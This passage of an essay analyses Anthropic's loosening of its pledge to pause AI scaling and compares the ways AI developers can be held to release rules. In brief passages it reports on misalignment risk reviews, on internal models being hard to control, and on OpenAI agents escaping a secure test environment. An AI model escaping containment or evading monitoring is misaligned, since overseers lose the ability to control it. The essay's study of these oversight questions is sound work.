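In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out including other companies' models in the baseline for judging its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It did allow for substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but an ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments and explain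 its decision publicly as far as possible.

A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed a broader escape clause. METR, a research organization then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and had advised Anthropic on its policy. The clause would let a developer continue if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe, which would be an embarrassing admission.

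### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it gave up the promise to pause. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits to some earlier lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to provide the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

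In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for level 3, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risk. That may be correct, but the company activated the level 3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Anyone who has bound themselves to a standard should look closely at a request to relax it just as it starts to apply, and in this case Anthropic both made the request and decided whether to grant it.

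Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the main promise, which its opening called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

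The company kept its level 3 protections and the idea of capability thresholds. But it turned most of the safeguards attached to higher thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry, and would not promise to follow them alone. The table compares the first version with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind capabilities | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations |
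| Future safeguards | Requirements | Public goals in a roadmap, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Public account of the risks | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review of that account | Not required | Required for heavily redacted reports on very capable models, or if the Trust asks |
| Who can amend the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |

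An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two cases in which the company must still delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

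Neither duty applies if Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the 2023 footnote was about, or if it can't find out what its competitors are doing. The company can still pause in these cases, as it made clearer in April 2026, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress no faster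 than before. The company admits that this threshold has been hard to define.

Some of the revisions made the policy stricter. Since April, for example, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the choice of reviewer needs its approval.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and disclosed in 2023 that this gave him a financial interest in the company.

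He credits the old policy with one clear success. Anthropic had to make its models hard to jailbreak, or trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required better filters and cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. The results for security were more mixed, because staff concentrated on preventing theft of the weights and may have neglected more ordinary weaknesses.

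His first argument for the change is that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after an expensive randomized trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The designers had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result is unlikely to persuade them.

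The second argument is that a lone pause would do little good. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. He expects that, without convincing evidence of danger, Anthropic would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but he doesn't think anyone can specify them reliably in advance.

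Karnofsky also argues that the penalty distorted the findings. The safeguards for the highest thresholds included protection against theft by governments, which he thought Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

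The rule Nora used for Daniel's money reproduces this effect. Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and missing a real crossing would mean a loss of 20 for the company. If a mistaken finding leads to an unnecessary pause, with a loss of 10, staff who consider only these losses will report a crossing when the chance is above 10/30, or 33%, so they will report that this model falls short. If a finding only means writing an extra report, with a loss of 0.5, they will report a crossing on the same evidence, because the chance only has to be above about 2.4%.

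On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like.

An outside decision-maker could also protect the finding without removing the penalty. Under the 2006 Dutch law, an outside psychiatrist had to confirm that the circumstances in a patient's directive had arisen. An outside body could similarly decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the company would still have to pause if it had. That body would face the same ambiguous tests, but it wouldn't lose money by giving an unwelcome answer. Under version 3.4, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible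 for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

### The dispute about the mast

Karnofsky acknowledges that people came to see the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds the company responsible for that impression. He always regarded the policy as a first version, and he points out that Anthropic had kept the right to revise it. He wanted the policy to make staff work urgently on safeguards and to give governments something to turn into law; a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims.

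One critic reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The critic had been asking about an apparent earlier promise not to advance the state of the art in AI. Employees denied making that promise but encouraged the critic to hold the company to the policy. Another critic thinks people chose careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what or who made important plans because of it.

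An exchange from 2023 shows how the misunderstanding could arise. A critic complained that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. An Anthropic researcher answered that they were very clear and quoted the sentence about pausing, which the company had printed in bold. When reminded of this in 2026, the researcher replied that he had been defending the clarity of the conditions and had not claimed that they would never change. The critic answered that the text had left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

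The critics also object more generally that a promise is no commitment if its maker can cancel it at will. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic could cancel this one at will, because the revision took a year of hard work. That effort is a real obstacle, comparable to the time a legislature spends repealing a law. But the work fell to the people who wanted the change, and nobody outside the company could refuse them.

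He would also like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. This is reasonable for an ordinary policy. But if Tom reconsidered the car keys from scratch whenever Maria asked, her earlier request would count for nothing. This kind of commitment needs some presumption against release, even if good evidence can overcome it.

### Impaired judgment or a warranted change of mind

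A company under commercial pressure can have worse judgment than usual if it gives too much weight to arguments for doing what is profitable. This differs from being drunk or manic, and the tests a binder might use on Daniel or Ruth give mixed results when applied to the company.

The test of whether the reason was foreseen counts most heavily against Anthropic. In 2023 it foresaw that it might want to excuse its own models by pointing to other companies' models, and it told itself not to. Maria likewise warned Tom about "I feel fine." A foreseen reason can prove stronger than expected, as thirst did for Holton's volunteer. But Anthropic acknowledged that the dilemma it described for a careful developer had not yet arisen, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation are not new.

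METR had foreseen the same reason and accepted it as a ground for release, which helps Anthropic's case. But METR's clause would have required the company to admit first that its scaling was unsafe. Karnofsky didn't believe it was, so Anthropic released itself earlier than the clause would have allowed. He considered waiting until Anthropic had to use its escape clause, but decided against it, partly because he expected a last-minute release to alarm nobody and to teach other developers that they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient.

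Acting early has some merit, since a patient should revise his directive while he is well, and Anthropic revised its policy before the burdensome thresholds applied. But unlike P, a company in a race has no obvious period between episodes when its judgment is sound. The revision also came two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble ruling out a lower threshold, so it resembles the case of the patient who revokes his directive on Monday and shows his first symptoms on Wednesday.

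Outside research confirms some of the facts. The research organization RAND had concluded that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards, so its inability to provide them is a reason to apply the policy.

The remaining tests are less informative. Karnofsky gave much the same reasons for a year, so the change was not a passing impulse, but the commercial pressure lasted just as long. Anthropic had never written down what its own impaired judgment would look like, so there was no description to compare its behaviour with. The company stood to gain from the change, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage. These interests justify extra scrutiny but don't show that his arguments are wrong, particularly as he has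 made them openly and against the expectations of many former colleagues.

This looks more like a considered change of mind than a lapse, but only part of it seems warranted. Experience had taught Anthropic that its tests were ambiguous and that the penalty put pressure on the people interpreting them. Those lessons support clearer triggers and an independent judge. Anthropic can justify dropping the general duty to pause only with the argument about competitors, which it had considered and rejected in 2023. It may have been wrong to reject that argument. If so, it would have done better to promise a pause only if competitors paused too, so that nobody relied on a broader promise.

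People who relied on Anthropic's promise have a complaint even if the new policy is better, just as the peasants would if the Russian nobleman had promised them his land and then kept it. Employees who joined because of the promise can at least resign, but they can't recover the years they spent at the company.

### What the replacement has done so far

The new policy replaces the old one's threatened pause with publicity, and it has had some effect on the company's work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, of building an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reported meeting the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The target wasn't trivial, since the company had been only moderately confident of success, but Anthropic also judged the result itself.

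Disagreement between the company and outsiders is a better test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

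Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. It also sought the review before its policy required one. Both facts suggest that publicity can bring out criticism a company would rather not hear. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning more easily than facts it had left out. Their criticism also did not oblige the company to delay anything.

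METR had much better access for two further publications on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This bears on Karnofsky's argument about pressure, because the penalty for crossing was much smaller by July, yet an outsider still thought the company might have missed a crossing. Either some of the pressure remained, or the threshold was hard to judge.

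Readers can't easily check which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, and notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely.

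Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this conclusion on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Karnofsky's supporters can cite this finding as the kind of candour he predicted, though critics can reply that Anthropic made it only after removing most of its consequences. In February, Karnofsky had warned that the company might cross its highest thresholds within two years and that the old policy would then require a pause or slowdown. The old and new thresholds differ, so it is uncertain whether the old one would have applied in November. It is also unclear whether the finding makes outside review compulsory, since that depends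 on whether a report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

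The pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back without a firm commitment. It doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction that no leading developer would stop *development* for long because of such a policy, since the pause concerns general release. The 2023 promise also covered training and specified what had to be in place before work could resume. Version 3.4 sets no such condition for ending a voluntary pause.

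## Who can hold an AI developer to its release rules

Anthropic could withdraw most of its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. The parties that might hold a developer to its rules range from the readers of a public pledge to the European Commission. They differ in what prompts them to act, who judges whether the developer has kept its rule, and how quickly and easily the developer can get out of it.

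### Public pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to define the level of risk it would find intolerable. Each also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance.

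METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with safety frameworks by December 2025. Nine of these frameworks set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The French developer Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework in mid-2026, and the commitments gave nobody the power to make it write one.

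Some companies have also reserved the right to relax their rules if a rival is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities, and even while it develops one with "Critical" capabilities. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival.

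In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would hold back development or release, or take extra precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind can invoke this condition by citing the general state of the industry, which is easier than pointing to a particular release, as OpenAI's clause requires.

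Meta's 2025 framework has no such escape clause, but its trigger has a similar effect. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached critical risk if it couldn't make the model safer. It defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. One careless release could therefore loosen the rules at several companies.

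Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but anyone can check the finding about pledges by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

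A developer can get out of a public pledge in a day by publishing a new version. Doing so draws criticism, but that seems to have deterred none of the four. Reputation is an especially weak constraint when all the leading companies loosen their promises together, because a disappointed customer has no stricter company to turn to. Anthropic still came first in the Index, with a C+.

Companies continue to sign pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others agreed in December 2026 to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development.

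### Boards, trusts and staff

A body inside the company can see more than the public and act faster. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews models, but the company's leaders can override it. Above them, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, even one the framework would allow. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement with state attorneys general in October 2025 as part of its restructuring, so it can't quietly abolish the committee's power.

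The other leading companies have weaker checks on releases. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment over its executives' objections, and one of the Institute's reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no veto over releases.

Even a board with a veto has to know about a problem to act on it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security for months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The board also has to withstand the reaction when it uses its power. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to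 leave. Directors who remember that dispute may hesitate to block a release, though it wasn't about a particular release.

Staff can also put pressure on their employers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills drew on more than two dozen sources to report that employees at both companies doubt whether their strongest internal models can ever be released safely. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, some of these models have been difficult or impossible to control during internal testing. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models.

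Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common this view is among thousands of employees. But they know the models, and many probably own shares that would rise in value after a release, so their doubts deserve some weight. The first of their three options also exposes a gap in any rule about releases. A company that never releases a model complies with the rule, but the model could still escape or be stolen.

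### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

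*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

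The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. An auditor can report problems to the board but can't stop a release. A developer can also choose a lenient auditor, narrow the audit's scope or hire a different auditor next time.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to assess them. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. The 2006 Dutch law on self-binding directives, by contrast, barred the second psychiatrist from taking any part in the patient's treatment.

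MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a better kind of audit, a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts and so couldn't prepare its model for them. It also reports that an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028. However, a compliance audit only checks whether a developer followed its framework, so a developer that loosens the framework first can still pass.

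### State law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also lets a large developer write and change the rules that bind it. The law requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which turns a public pledge into a legal duty. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. After a material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point because it required the company to publish a change *before* acting on it.

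Suppose a developer finds on Monday that its new model doesn't meet the standard in its framework. If it releases the model on Tuesday, it breaks the law. If it lowers that standard on Tuesday and releases the model on Wednesday, it may only have to publish an explanation, which it can do four weeks later. The law prevents a company from quietly ignoring its promises and makes it explain itself, but doesn't hold it to its earlier decision.

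New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the removal of that ban, which was the part of the bill that a company couldn't rewrite.

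The penalties are also small. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

### European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act. Under the Code, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

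The developer makes that judgment first, but its decision is no longer final. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is about eleven days' revenue.

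A developer can rewrite its framework here too, but the new version still has to satisfy the Act. To avoid the Act's requirements, it can challenge the Commission in court or keep the model off the European market. The main weakness is timing, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release and an investigation can take months. That may be soon enough for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

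### Access before release

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which companies may submit a model for a government check up to 30 days before release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, describes a classified threshold for the models the framework covers, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government has not published the framework.

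The commercial pressure will be just as strong in 30 days, so this delay is useful only for giving testers time to find flaws, and only if someone then acts on what they find. If testers find half of the remaining serious flaws every ten days, they would find 87.5% of them in 30 days. But the words "up to" allow a company to hand over its model one day before release, which would give testers time to find only about 7%.

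Officially, a company can decline to take part, or can release the model when the time is up, but in practice the government has stronger tools. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, and didn't let it return until 1 July. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* relays a report that the White House had earlier asked Anthropic not to widen access to another model, Mythos. A developer that skips a voluntary test may reasonably fear similar treatment. That fear makes the delay more binding, but because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials are applying it fairly.

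### Agreements among rivals

An agreement to pause together would answer Anthropic's argument that a lone pause helps less careful competitors.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help with a plan to slow AI development, according to Nolan (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide cooperation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

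Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the competitors illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

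Four executives have said publicly that they like the idea, which falls well short of a contract. The suit shows why an agreement between companies is a weak way to bind them at present. If the agreement violated antitrust law, no court would enforce it, so any company could leave at will. Those that stayed could owe consumers triple damages. Fear of such suits may also discourage companies from writing down precise terms. The Future of Life Institute found that the companies' calls for a joint pause did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate. Amodei had asked the government to mediate, "or at least enable", the talks.

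Even a lawful agreement would need inspection. For example, if a company that secretly continues training gains 4 for every month it goes undetected, then loses 12 when its rivals find out and resume, it comes out ahead by staying hidden for more than three months. A law that applied to everyone would also need inspectors, but it would raise no antitrust problem, and the plaintiffs say they would accept such a law.

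### The case for leaving developers discretion

Nobody can yet write a good release rule far in advance. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as allowing flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A strict rule against releasing any such model would have kept it from the people who needed to fix those flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organizations to secure their software, which a rule written two years earlier might well have prohibited.

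Outsiders also make mistakes. They know less about the model than its developers do, and they have motives of their own. The public will blame an assessor who approves a dangerous model, but hardly anyone will notice if she delays a useful one, so she may refuse approval too often. A government that can block a release could use that power against a company it dislikes.

Developers sometimes hold back without an outside order. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord's move towards self-regulation in many ways a positive step. The pauses count in favour of leaving developers some discretion, although OpenAI's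 came after an escape, and a release rule is supposed to take effect before one happens.

The value of discretion depends on how well developers use it and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose 100 models fail a written rule, but 70 of them are safe enough to release. Applying the rule strictly holds back all 100. A developer with discretion correctly releases the 70 safe models but, under commercial pressure, also talks itself into releasing 18 of the 30 dangerous ones. An outside assessor holds back 14 of the safe models and approves 6 of the dangerous ones. The table gives the total loss from each arrangement, counting each safe model held back as a loss of 1.

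| Loss from each dangerous release | Developer decides | Outside assessor decides | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 70 |
| 5 | 90 | 44 | 70 |
| 20 | 360 | 134 | 70 |

Discretion is best for small risks, the assessor for moderate ones and the fixed rule for severe ones. If the developer using its own discretion released only 5 of the dangerous models, it would do better than the assessor at every level of harm, and better than the fixed rule as long as each dangerous release caused a loss of less than 14. Defenders of discretion and their critics therefore disagree largely about how badly commercial pressure distorts a developer's judgment. The retreat from pause commitments is some evidence that commercial pressure distorts judgment, but it does not show by how much.

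### Matching the design to the failure

An outside assessor would help with the ambiguous tests that troubled Anthropic, but she needs access to the evidence and shouldn't depend on the developer for her next contract. A regulator could assign assessors from an approved list and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. The developer could keep the final decision, which would preserve some discretion, as long as the assessor could publish her objection.

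A separate assessor is little help if the developer can change the standard she applies. California could let companies tighten their frameworks immediately but require them to publish any loosening six months before it takes effect. A developer whose model failed could still argue that the rule was wrong, but changing the rule wouldn't allow the model's release for six months, so the developer would have less reason to loosen a rule just to release one model. A company might announce looser rules long before it needed them, but outsiders would then have six months to object. The delay could also hold back a harmless model because of a badly written rule, so the assessor should be able to shorten it. Finland's parliament can similarly shorten the wait for a constitutional amendment with five-sixths of the votes.

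A developer could have the right to go ahead in circumstances that nobody foresaw if it accepts a penalty. OpenAI's clause already imposes one, since the company has to admit publicly that it is lowering its requirements. A fine could add to this, but $1 million is far too little to offset the temptation, and the money shouldn't go to the assessor. Penalties are unsuitable for the gravest risks, because a developer that badly underestimates the danger would gladly accept them, and they wouldn't undo the harm. A flat prohibition is better for those risks, preferably one that covers internal use and binds competitors too.

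No existing arrangement for holding a developer to its release rules has all these features. The European rules come closest, because the Commission can reject a developer's judgment and impose fines large enough to matter.

| Binder | What triggers it | Who judges | How the developer gets out | How fast | Cost of getting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Outsiders notice a breach or a change | The press, customers and staff | Publishes a new version | Same day | Criticism |
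| Board or trust | A planned release or an internal warning | Directors or trustees | Overrules its advisers or replaces directors | Days to months | Resignations and public conflict |
| Auditor under the accord | The audit contract | A firm the developer chooses | Narrows the audit, changes auditor or ignores the findings | At once, or at the next contract | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| California and New York laws | A breach of the developer's own framework | The state attorney general and the courts | Rewrites the framework first | At once | A published explanation |
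| EU AI Act and Code | A suspected breach or a serious risk | The Commission, subject to the courts | Wins its case or leaves the EU market | Months for a case | Legal costs or lost European sales |
| US access before release | A planned release above a classified threshold | Government testers | Declines to take part or waits | At once, or within 30 days | Lost time, and possibly export controls |
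| Agreement among rivals | Undefined so far | Nobody so far | Leaves | At once | Rivals also resume |
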